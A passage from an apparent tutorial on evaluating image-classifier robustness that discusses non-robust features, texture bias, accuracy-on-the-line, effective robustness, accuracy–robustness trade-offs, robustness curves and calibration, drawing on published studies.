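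He also made a toy problem in which the classifier has to tell all-black images from all-white ones. A classifier can be perfectly robust on this problem to changes of up to 0.9. But when 10% of the training labels were wrong and a network was trained until it had memorised them, a change of 0.01 flipped almost every answer. The brittleness in this case came entirely from overfitting to the wrong labels.

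The original team accepted these results in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) and said that they had never meant to rule out such bugs. They claim that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because useful but fragile patterns would remain. Both sides' experiments support this narrower claim.

Researchers still disagree about what the patterns are. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) argue that many are small parts of things people see, such as a cat's whiskers. They took classifiers trained only on the perturbation patterns and tested them on images rebuilt to contain only robust features. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, accuracy should have been no better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. With random classes, it was 21% to 23%. In a stricter version with fixed wrong classes, it was only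 11% to 14%, so the link is weak there.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that the patterns were of little use to networks that learn from images without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. They call the patterns shortcuts that suit one way of training.

A successful attack therefore doesn't prove that the classifier has learned nonsense. It may be using patterns that do predict the label in this benchmark. The error still counts as brittleness, because a person looking at the image sees a horse.

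### Texture, shape and other shortcuts

Classifiers can also rely on features that people see but give less weight. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019) with images whose shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time and a ResNet-50 about 22%.

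They then repainted ImageNet's training images in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer helped to predict the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape about 81% of the time and was more accurate on images with many kinds of distortion.

A cat covered in elephant skin has no single correct label, so this test measures a classifier's preference for shape or texture, not its error rate. It also doesn't prove that reliance on texture caused a particular drop in accuracy. The repainted images are more varied than photographs, and more variety in training can improve robustness on its own. The gain doesn't extend to every test, since training on painting styles did not help ResNet-50 on the VQGAN-altered images.

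The same method works for other suspected shortcuts. If a tester thinks a classifier recognises horses by the grass, she can paste the same horses onto sand and other animals onto grass. If the answers follow the background, she has found a cause. Pasting leaves visible edges, which could also lower accuracy, so she needs to paste the horses onto different grass as a control. She can attribute the drop to the background only if accuracy falls much further on sand.

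### A test on medical images

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, ran the mislabelled-training experiment on five sets of small medical images, including tissue samples and chest X-rays. They also asked whether fragile features explain why accuracy drops on images with ordinary corruptions such as noise and blur. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, because some diagnoses are much rarer than others.

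Classifiers trained only on the perturbation patterns did better than chance on all five sets. They scored 59% on tissue samples, where guessing would give 11%, and 82% on pneumonia X-rays, where guessing would give 50%. But the researchers chose the target classes at random, so leaked visible features may account for part of these scores.

They then compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which discourages a network from using fragile features:

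| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue samples, clean | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Tissue samples, corrupted | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans, clean | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| Retinal scans, corrupted | 27.7% | 60.9% |

On these two sets, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 10 to 12 points on clean images and raised it by 21 to 33 points on corrupted ones. It also helped on corrupted images in two of the other three sets, but not on the pneumonia X-rays.

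This fits the idea that fragile features cause much of the drop under corruption, and the classifiers that used only those features also fell to little better than chance on most of the corrupted sets. But adversarial training changes a network in other ways too, and on MNIST-C it made accuracy worse. Mouton and colleagues did not try training on varied images, which might have closed much of the gap without adversarial training. They tested only artificial corruptions, so it is unknown whether the benefit extends to images from a different hospital.

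### The same pictures with different pixel values

Robust accuracy can also change a great deal when the subject of the pictures and the training method stay the same. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues made new versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 that people can recognise as easily as the originals. They smoothed the digits, which adds grey pixels, and saturated the photographs, which pushes pixel values towards 0 and 1. They retrained networks on each version and tested them on that same version, so there was no distribution shift between training and testing.

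On CIFAR-10, strongly saturating the images raised the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks from 43.2% to 79.7%, with the attack budget held at 8/255. Their clean accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.0%, while the clean accuracy of ordinary networks hardly changed. Making the images less saturated than the originals lowered robust accuracy to 33.0%. On MNIST, smoothing the images reduced robust accuracy substantially but had little effect on clean accuracy, perhaps because rounding pixels to black and white no longer works once many are grey.

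One likely reason for the CIFAR-10 result is that saturation moves pixel values further apart while the budget stays the same. If two neighbouring pixels have values of 0.45 and 0.55, an adversary who can move each by 0.03 removes more than half of the difference between them. If saturation has spread them to 0.25 and 0.75, she removes about an eighth. (The attack was PGD with only ten steps on CIFAR-10, so all of these robust accuracies may be somewhat too high.)

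Ding and colleagues found that even adjusting the exposure of images can change robust accuracy. They raised every CIFAR-10 pixel value to a power between 0.6 and 1.4, as photo software does to brighten or darken a picture. The clean accuracy of ordinary networks stayed almost constant, but the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks varied widely.

How much accuracy a network loses under attack depends on its task as well as its images. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, blended each MNIST digit half-and-half with a CIFAR-10 photograph. They trained some networks to name the digit in these blends and others to name the object. Although both groups saw the same kind of image, the digit networks generally kept a larger share of their clean accuracy under FGSM, the one-step attack. The digit networks kept a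 smaller share than networks trained on plain MNIST digits, so the images also had an effect.

Therefore, if one classifier has a robust accuracy of 80% on one dataset and another has 45% on a different dataset, the difference is no evidence that the second classifier or its training method is worse. It may come from the exposure of the photographs. To compare two training methods, a tester should use the same images, processed in the same way, for both.

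## Does accuracy on the original test set predict robustness?

Accuracy on the original test set (clean accuracy) predicts accuracy on newly collected photographs well, with some important exceptions, but it is almost useless for predicting accuracy under adversarial perturbations. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network and the leading adversarially trained one can both have a clean accuracy of about 94%, but under attack the first scores 0% and the second 75%.

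### A nearly straight line

The line for CIFAR-10.1 came from 30 classifiers. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller and colleagues repeated the comparison on many more test sets with more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks. They measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in accuracy on the harder set that a straight line explains.

| Original test set | Harder test set | R² |
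|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 (re-collected) | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 (re-collected) | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes) | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, brightness | 0.940 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 (re-collected) | 0.996 |

Changing a network's training settings, stopping its training early or using only 1% of the training images changed its accuracy, but the network stayed on the same line.

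These fits use rescaled axes because a straight line can't fit the whole range of ordinary percentages. For example, the CIFAR-10.1 line predicts an accuracy of −49% for a classifier that guesses at random. Miller and colleagues convert each accuracy with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, which turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. On this scale, the change from 93% to 97% is four times as large as the change from 50% to 54%.

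The rescaling also changes which classifiers look robust. On CIFAR-10.1, AlexNet lost 13.1 percentage points, the 15-layer VGG lost 8.1 and the best network lost 4.1. On the probit scale, they lost 0.42, 0.44 and 0.42. By this measure, the best network is no more robust than AlexNet, and it lost fewer percentage points because it started closer to 100%.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model that produces such a line. Suppose the images of two classes form two round Gaussian clouds, and a classifier separates them with a weighted sum. Its accuracy is $\Phi(s)$, where $s$ is the distance from a cloud's centre to the classifier's boundary, in standard deviations. If a shift multiplies the distance between the centres by $\alpha$ and the width of the clouds by $\gamma$, then for every classifier

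$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{orig}})$$

With $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 1$, a classifier at 97.7% falls to 91.9% and one at 84.1% falls to 75.8%. The relation is only approximate because the clouds may also move in a random direction. In thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any classifier's weights, so the movement has little effect. An adversary who knows the weights can choose the direction that does the most harm, and then the line disappears. (The model is only an illustration. It predicts the same ratio for every classifier, but on CIFAR-10.1 the ratio is 0.54 for AlexNet and 0.78 for the best network.)

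A high R² over a wide range of accuracies makes the original test set a good guide for choosing between a 93% classifier and a 97% one, but not between two that are half a percentage point apart. Ten of the classifiers that Recht and colleagues tested scored between 96.2% and 97.1% on the original images, and between 89.5% and 93.0% on the new ones. One with 96.2% did better on the new images than two with 96.6%, although all three differences are within sampling error.

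### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, argue that a classifier deserves credit for robustness only if it does better on the harder set than its clean accuracy predicts. They call the difference effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{orig}}(f)\big)$$

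Here $\beta$ is the accuracy that the line for ordinary classifiers predicts. The best classifier on CIFAR-10.1 scored 97.1% on the original set, so its predicted accuracy is 1.62 × 97.1 − 65.51, or 91.8%. It scored 93.0% on CIFAR-10.1, which gives an effective robustness of 1.2 points. The 95% confidence interval for this score is 91.8% to 94.0%, so the effective robustness is barely distinguishable from zero. This classifier was also the best of 30, and the top score in a group is usually partly luck. DARC scored 1.5 points below its predicted accuracy.

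Comparing two versions of one network on the same images gives better evidence. The best network was trained with Cutout, which hides a random square of each training image. Cutout raised the network's accuracy on the original test set by only 0.12 points. The line predicts that this would raise accuracy on the new set by 0.2 points, but it rose by about 1.5 points.

A classifier with high effective robustness can still be a poor choice, because another may be more accurate on both test sets. For example, suppose a hypothetical network scores 88% on CIFAR-10 and 84% on CIFAR-10.1. The line predicts 77% on CIFAR-10.1, so the network's effective robustness is seven points. The plain VGG network is still more accurate on both sets, with 93.0% and 84.9%. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the harder set when a developer applies a method to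 a given network. A useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, including 86 whose developers had tried to make them robust. They found that most of these attempts did not raise accuracy on newly collected photographs above what the model's accuracy on the original test set predicted. Training on much more data was the main exception, but the gains were small. One network trained with 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, compared with a predicted loss of 8.6.

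### Shifts that break the line

Gaussian noise is a puzzling exception because it is so simple. Miller and colleagues suspected that it weakens the linear relationship because it is independent from pixel to pixel, whereas neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be alike. When they replaced it with noise that had the same correlations between pixels as CIFAR-10 images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. The Gaussian model predicts this, since the correlated noise widens the clouds without changing their shape.

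The linear relationship also fails to hold on Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images from several hospitals, which stain and scan their samples differently. Among models that scored 95% on images from the training hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. Someone choosing among these models by clean accuracy could easily have picked one that failed at the new hospital.

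Higher accuracy on the original test set can even go with lower accuracy on a shifted one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the data, combined with many features irrelevant to the class, can be enough to cause this negative correlation. To fit a wrong label, a classifier has to rely on irrelevant details, and it may then make errors when those details change.

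A reversal may also be hidden inside a test set that shows the usual line. In this invented example, the better classifier relies more on grass to recognise horses:

| | Original images | New images, usual backgrounds (80%) | New images, unusual backgrounds (20%) | All new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 90% | 80% | 60% | 76% |
| Classifier B | 95% | 90% | 40% | 80% |

B is ahead on the new set as a whole but 20 points behind on the unusual backgrounds. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard benchmarks and found groups of similar images on which the line does not hold. MIT's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes a medical example from this work. Some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst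 on up to 75% of patients at another, even though their average performance there was high. A search through enough groups will find some reversals by chance, so a tester should check any such group on classifiers that were not used in the search.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that benchmarks show a linear relationship between original and shifted accuracy because they lack the shifts that would make shortcuts harmful. This is a plausible criticism of CIFAR-10.1, which reuses CIFAR-10's search words, so grass is probably as good a sign of a horse in one set as in the other. The close fit on CIFAR-10.1 is therefore weak evidence that original accuracy would predict accuracy on images without the grass.

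Less evidence exists for generated images, and it is mixed. In the small comparison by Buzhinsky and colleagues, higher clean accuracy was associated with greater resistance to latent changes. However, clean accuracy did not predict the gap between ConvNeXt and Swin on VQGAN-altered images.

### Networks pretrained on other images

A network first trained on images from outside the benchmark may depart from the line, depending on how it is then adapted to the benchmark. Miller and colleagues further trained ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10, and the networks became more accurate on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 but stayed on the ordinary line. When the researchers instead restricted the ImageNet networks' answers to CIFAR-10's classes, without further training, the networks fell on a higher line, closer to equal accuracy on the two sets.

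Those networks had never trained on CIFAR-10, so their training gave them no advantage on it. Some of the usual drop therefore seems to come from networks learning the peculiarities of CIFAR-10's training images. But these networks were still less accurate on CIFAR-10.2 than on CIFAR-10, so CIFAR-10.2 must also have harder images or worse labels.

Networks trained on huge web collections often have high effective robustness, and researchers disagree about why. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, point out that the makers of older test sets chose image styles absent from ImageNet, but a web collection is so varied that it may well include those styles. A network trained on thousands of cartoon lions isn't facing a distribution shift when it classifies another, so a high score on cartoons may only show that it has learned that style.

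Overlap probably doesn't explain everything, because the best web-trained network also did well on LAION-C, whose distortions should be rare online. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation either. Taori and colleagues found that one network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points on ImageNetV2. Cutting ImageNet's training set to as little as a thirty-second of its size lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. The content of the extra images seems to matter more than their number, so a tester needs to know what a pretrained network was trained on before she can interpret its score.

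### Two studies that disagree about attacks

Nearly all ordinary networks fail at the usual perturbation budgets, so researchers compare them by how large a perturbation it takes to cause an error. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, found that it took larger perturbations to cause errors in more accurate networks. For one picture of a tiger shark, the perturbation changed pixel values (out of 255) by at most 1 for VGG-16 and at most 9 for the more accurate ResNet-152. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, reported instead that smaller perturbations were enough to cause errors in more accurate networks.

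| | Rozsa and colleagues | Su and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 8 for ImageNet | 18 for ImageNet |
| Images | 10,000 training images that all eight classify correctly | 1,000 validation images, leaving out each network's errors |
| Search | Moves in one fixed direction until the answer changes | Takes many steps and recalculates the direction |
| Aim in the main comparison | A change of answer | A particular wrong class, chosen at random |
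| More accurate networks needed | Larger perturbations | Smaller perturbations |

The two studies probably conflict mainly because they used different search methods. A search in one fixed direction can miss a much smaller harmful perturbation in another, so it overestimates how much change a network can withstand. The overestimate may be worst for accurate networks on their own training images, where the loss is close to zero and its slope is a poor guide to the best search direction. Neither study tested this explanation, but Su and colleagues' searches come closer to finding the smallest harmful perturbation.

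Their conclusion has a weakness of its own. They summarise the trade-off with a formula for the average $\ell_\infty$ size of the perturbation, with pixel values between 0 and 1:

$$\text{size} = 0.062 + 0.029\,\ln(1 - \mathrm{acc})$$

The formula gives 0.038 for AlexNet, with an accuracy of 56.9%, and 0.011 for NASNet, with 82.7%. But they fitted it to only six of the 18 networks, those on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other network beat them on both accuracy and robustness. Along such a frontier, robustness by definition falls as accuracy rises. The formula also reaches zero at an accuracy of 88%, which ordinary ImageNet classifiers have since passed.

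The other networks fit the trade-off less well. A small MobileNet with 59.1% accuracy was among the most vulnerable. Within the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families, deeper networks were generally more accurate and also slightly more robust to $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, which agrees with the earlier study. Su and colleagues concluded that a network's design matters more than its size. Clean accuracy alone therefore doesn't reliably predict which of two ordinary networks is easier to attack.

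### A task with an unavoidable trade-off

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that for some tasks any robust classifier must pay this price, however much training data it has. In their example, the label $y$ is +1 or −1. One strong feature matches the label 95% of the time, and $d$ weak features each lean slightly towards it:

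$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } 0.95 \\ -y & \text{with probability } 0.05 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

With 10,000 weak features and $\eta = 0.03$, each feature is almost useless alone, but their average has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01. A classifier that uses the sign of this average is right 99.9% of the time. An adversary who can change every feature by 0.06 moves the mean to $-0.03y$, and the classifier is then right 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack, because a change of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1.

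No classifier can avoid this trade-off. Suppose one has a clean accuracy of 99%. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of cases, and even if all the classifier's errors are among these, it gets at least four-fifths of them right. To do so, it must rely on the weak features over the strong one. An adversary can then take a case in which the strong feature is right and shift the weak features by 0.06, which makes it look exactly like a clean case from the other class with a wrong strong feature. The classifier will misclassify at least four-fifths of these shifted cases. It can be right on at most a fifth of the 95% of cases in which the strong feature is right, which limits its robust accuracy to 19%. At a clean accuracy of 96%, the same argument gives a limit of 76%.

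### Are real image classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that image benchmarks aren't like this. They measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance between each training image and the nearest training image of another class. The smallest distance in CIFAR-10 was 0.212, nearly seven times the usual budget of 0.031 (8/255). In MNIST it was 0.737.

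If whole classes are this far apart, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists. It would assign each image to the class that contains the nearest possible image. After a perturbation of 0.031, a CIFAR-10 image is still within 0.031 of its own class and at least 0.181 from any other, so the classifier's answer can't change. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods.

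The proof is sound, but the measurements don't show that its assumption holds, because data from the trade-off example would pass the same test. In a sample of 50,000 points from that example, even the two closest points of different classes would differ by about 4 in at least one feature, about 70 times the budget of 0.06. With so many features, two random points almost always differ a lot in at least one. So even if the images in a dataset are far apart, there may still be a trade-off across the wider population of images they were sampled from.

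The distance between existing images is also a poor guide to what a person would see after a perturbation, because a handwritten 3 can become a recognisable 5 without coming close to any 5 in the dataset. Tramèr and colleagues changed the class of about a fifth of MNIST digits with perturbations of at most 0.3, although digits of different classes are more than twice that distance apart.

The training results of Yang and colleagues are better evidence for their view. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of about 93% on perturbed training images but only 43.5% on perturbed test images, so its robustness didn't generalise well to new images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, raised another robust network's accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3% and its clean accuracy from 84.5% to 84.7%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*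 (2024) also says the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data. When Wu and colleagues added 50 million generated images, clean and robust accuracy each rose by about 17 points. Much of the trade-off seen in early experiments therefore came from too little data, though nobody has shown that more data would remove the rest.

### What robust classifiers lose on clean images

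VanillaBench measures the remaining cost. Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust models with that of the best ordinary model for each dataset, and also with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. The table gives the average gaps in percentage points. (CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.)

| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Behind the best ordinary model | Behind the same or a similar design | Behind exactly the same design |
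|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The gap of 12.0 points on CIFAR-10 overstates the cost of robustness, because the best ordinary model, at 99.5%, also has a different design. The gap of 7.6 points is a fairer estimate, but 94 of the 184 matches across all four rows use a related network because nobody had published the exact one's ordinary accuracy. Some of these stand-ins are smaller than the robust network, which probably makes the cost look too low. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 also trained on extra data, which would have the same effect. (Some captions in the paper contradict its tables. One puts every CIFAR-10 model's clean accuracy below 64%, while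 the tables give an average of 87.5%.)

The most robust models lose less clean accuracy than robust models do on average. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 have an average clean accuracy of 93.7%, which is 5.9 points below the best ordinary model and six points above the average for all 98 robust models. In the other three rows, the ten most robust models are also more accurate than their groups. Among adversarially trained models, then, higher clean accuracy tends to go with higher robust accuracy, probably because larger networks, more data and better training improve both. This pattern does not hold across all classifiers, because the most accurate ones have had no adversarial training and fail under attack.

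### Does one kind of robustness predict another?

Taori and colleagues found that effective robustness on synthetic tests was a poor predictor of effective robustness on the new photographs in ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Testers therefore still need to collect new photographs. Some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted accuracy on new photographs better than the average across corruptions did, but training on them did not give models substantial effective robustness on those photographs.

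Adversarial training does help on some other tests. Taori and colleagues used short runs of video frames that look nearly alike to a person, and scored each classifier on its worst frame. On one such set, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but their accuracy averaged 8.5 points lower than that of comparable ordinary networks because their clean accuracy was lower. On ImageNet-R, the set of drawings and sculptures, one adversarially trained network was 22.7 points more accurate than predicted from its clean accuracy, and 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart.

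The benefit of adversarial training can depend on the images as well as the kind of change. It improves accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images but lowers it on corrupted MNIST images. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, analyse one possible cause, a shortcut in the training data. In a standard example, most photographs of water birds have water behind them, so a classifier can use either the bird or the background. An $\ell_\infty$ attack changes every feature by up to the same amount, which does more damage to whichever feature separates the classes less clearly. If the background separates them more clearly than the bird does, training on perturbed images can make the classifier rely more on the background, which lowers accuracy on water birds photographed on land.

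If the bird is the clearer signal, training on perturbed images instead makes the classifier more robust to a change of background. Wang and colleagues found that this robustness also improved with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations when the link between bird and background was only moderately strong. They tested these predictions on artificial Gaussian data, so it remains open whether the same conditions decide the outcome in real photographs.

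## Choosing what to report besides accuracy

Accuracy on harder test sets is a good basic measure of robustness, but it leaves out things users need to know. Two classifiers can have the same accuracy on blurred photographs even if one gives its wrong answers with 99% confidence and the other with 55%. A good report therefore includes a few other measures alongside accuracy. Testers can calculate several of these from the answers they already have.

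### Why accuracy should stay

A buyer can use accuracy to work out how many mistakes users would see. If a system labels 10,000 foggy photographs a day with 75% accuracy, it makes 2,500 mistakes a day, and the buyer can estimate what those would cost. She can't do this with a mean corruption error of 77, because it only measures the system's errors relative to AlexNet's.

Accuracy has the same unit on every test set, so a reader can compare 94% on clean images with 75% on corrupted ones and 0% under attack. Anyone with the labels and the classifier's answers can recompute it, and its sampling error can be calculated with a standard formula. A classifier can't get a high score by giving the same answer every time, as it could on a measure of stability alone.

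Other common measures, such as the accuracy drop and effective robustness (accuracy beyond what clean accuracy predicts), are calculated from accuracies. Reporting the accuracies themselves is better, because a reader who knows only that accuracy fell by two points can't tell whether it fell from 97% to 95% or from 80% to 78%.

### Answers that change in both directions

Suppose a classifier gets 850 of 1,000 images right, and a tester then rotates every image by five degrees. The classifier now gets 40 of those 850 wrong, but it also gets 40 right that it had missed before. Its accuracy is 85% both times, so the accuracy drop is zero, although the rotation has spoiled 40 correct answers. A paired table shows this:

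| | Right after rotation | Wrong after rotation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 810 | 40 | 850 |
| Wrong before | 40 | 110 | 150 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

Reports usually give only the totals, but the four inner cells also make small drops easier to confirm. Suppose 60 images had gone from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right, a drop of three points. If the tester treats the two accuracies as coming from separate samples, the margin of error on the drop is 3.3 points, so the drop could be chance. But she used the same 1,000 images both times, so only the 90 changed results affect the margin. It is then $1.96 \times \sqrt{90}/1000$, or 1.9 points, and the drop is probably real.

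(Under an adversarial attack there are no gains to count. The unperturbed image is itself within the budget, so a classifier that gets it wrong has already failed.)

Gains and losses can also cancel out when a developer retrains a classifier. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo trained networks on versions of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with extra hard images (*Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, 2023). They rated an image's difficulty by how often various earlier systems misclassified it. Training on more hard images could make a network better on hard images but worse on easy ones, especially if few easy ones remained in the training set.

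Overall accuracy is an average over difficulty levels $h$, weighted by the share of images $p(h)$ at each level:

$$\mathrm{acc} = \sum_h p(h)\,\mathrm{acc}(h)$$

In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 test images are easy and 200 are hard. The old network gets 95% of the easy images and 45% of the hard ones right, and the retrained network gets 90% and 65%. Both have an overall accuracy of 85%. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against difficulty instead, which would show the difference between the two networks. A tester can also use the plot to calculate accuracy for a different mix of easy and hard images, as long as the images at each level of difficulty are a fair sample of that level. But their difficulty ratings come from other classifiers, so an image that any person would find easy can count as hard.

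### Accuracy at every perturbation budget

Robust accuracy depends on the perturbation budget, but many papers report it for only one. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) checked 22 papers from three leading conferences and found that 12 gave results for a single budget. They then tested five small CIFAR-10 networks at three budgets. The table shows their results, with error rates converted to accuracies.

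| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss (minimises a provable bound on the worst-case loss) | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Wide margins plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Wide margins for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training is the best method at 1/255 and the worst of the four robust methods at 8/255. The networks have only four layers, so all the accuracies are low, but researchers commonly use these budgets. An author with these results could choose a budget that favours her own method.

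The remedy is a robustness curve, which plots accuracy against the budget $\varepsilon$. Göpfert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed such curves as a replacement for measurements at single budgets. To draw one, a tester finds the size $d_i$ of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier get image $i$ wrong, with $d_i = 0$ if it is wrong already. Then

$$\mathrm{acc}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[d_i > \varepsilon]$$

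If the smallest perturbations that cause a classifier to mislabel five images are 0, 3, 6, 9 and 20 (all divided by 255), its accuracy is 80% with no attack, 60% at 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and 20% at 12/255. Like any accuracy measured under attack, a measured curve of accuracy against perturbation size is an upper bound on the classifier's true robust accuracy.

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, plotted these curves for eight CIFAR-10 and eight ImageNet classifiers. For each image, they used binary search to find the smallest budget at which the attack succeeded. They also plotted accuracy against the number of attack steps, which shows whether the attack had converged.

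The median of the $d_i$ is a useful one-number summary, because it is the budget at which accuracy falls to 50%. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results for an attack much like PGD, with pixel values between 0 and 1:

| Defence | Median smallest perturbation | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES (a form of adversarial training) | 0.037 | 56.8% |
| PGD adversarial training | 0.030 | 48.3% |
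| ADP (three networks trained to differ) | 0.008 | 12.2% |
| JPEG compression before classifying | 0.008 | 3.2% |

The last two defences have the same median, but at 8/255 ADP classifies almost four times as many images correctly. The median can't replace the curve because it doesn't show how many images withstand much larger perturbations.

Dong and colleagues also found that the curves of the two best defences cross. TRADES is more accurate than PGD adversarial training at a budget of 0.05 and less accurate at 0.15. They conclude that researchers should compare whole curves. But this crossing is a weak reason to prefer the PGD network, because a budget of 0.15, about 38/255, is large enough to change what people see in some CIFAR-10 images. A tester should mark the budget at which people's labels start to change and ignore the curve beyond it. The crossings that Risse and colleagues found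 matter more because they occur at or below 8/255.

A curve can also reveal training that fits one budget too closely. On MNIST, Risse and colleagues found that the curve of a network trained for a budget of 0.1 bends at about 0.1. Training may have made the network resist perturbations only up to that size, which a test at 0.1 alone would not show.

### Confidence on harder images

If a classifier is unsure of its wrong answers, its user can send doubtful images to a person. This works only if the classifier is well calibrated, so that about 80% of its answers given with 80% confidence are right. The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of images $n_b$ in each bin $b$:

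$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\big|$$

In a hypothetical test on 1,000 foggy images, a classifier gives 600 answers with an average confidence of 95%, and 80% of them are right. It gives the other 400 with an average confidence of 60%, and 50% of them are right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13. On average, it is overconfident by 13 percentage points.

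Accuracy doesn't measure this fault, because developers can change a classifier's confidence without changing any of its answers. The standard method, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by a constant before the softmax step. For the misclassified cat picture in the softmax example, dividing the scores by 2 lowers the confidence from 0.87 to 0.70, but the classifier still picks the same wrong class.

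*Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021) cites earlier findings that a classifier's confidence becomes less reliable on corrupted images. It adjusts the confidence using images corrupted on purpose at increasing strengths, without retraining the network. A fair test of such a classifier needs corruptions that the developer did not use for the adjustment. Testers can copy the design of *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), which measures calibration as well as accuracy on rotated and shifted MNIST digits, and on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images with 16 corruptions at five strengths.

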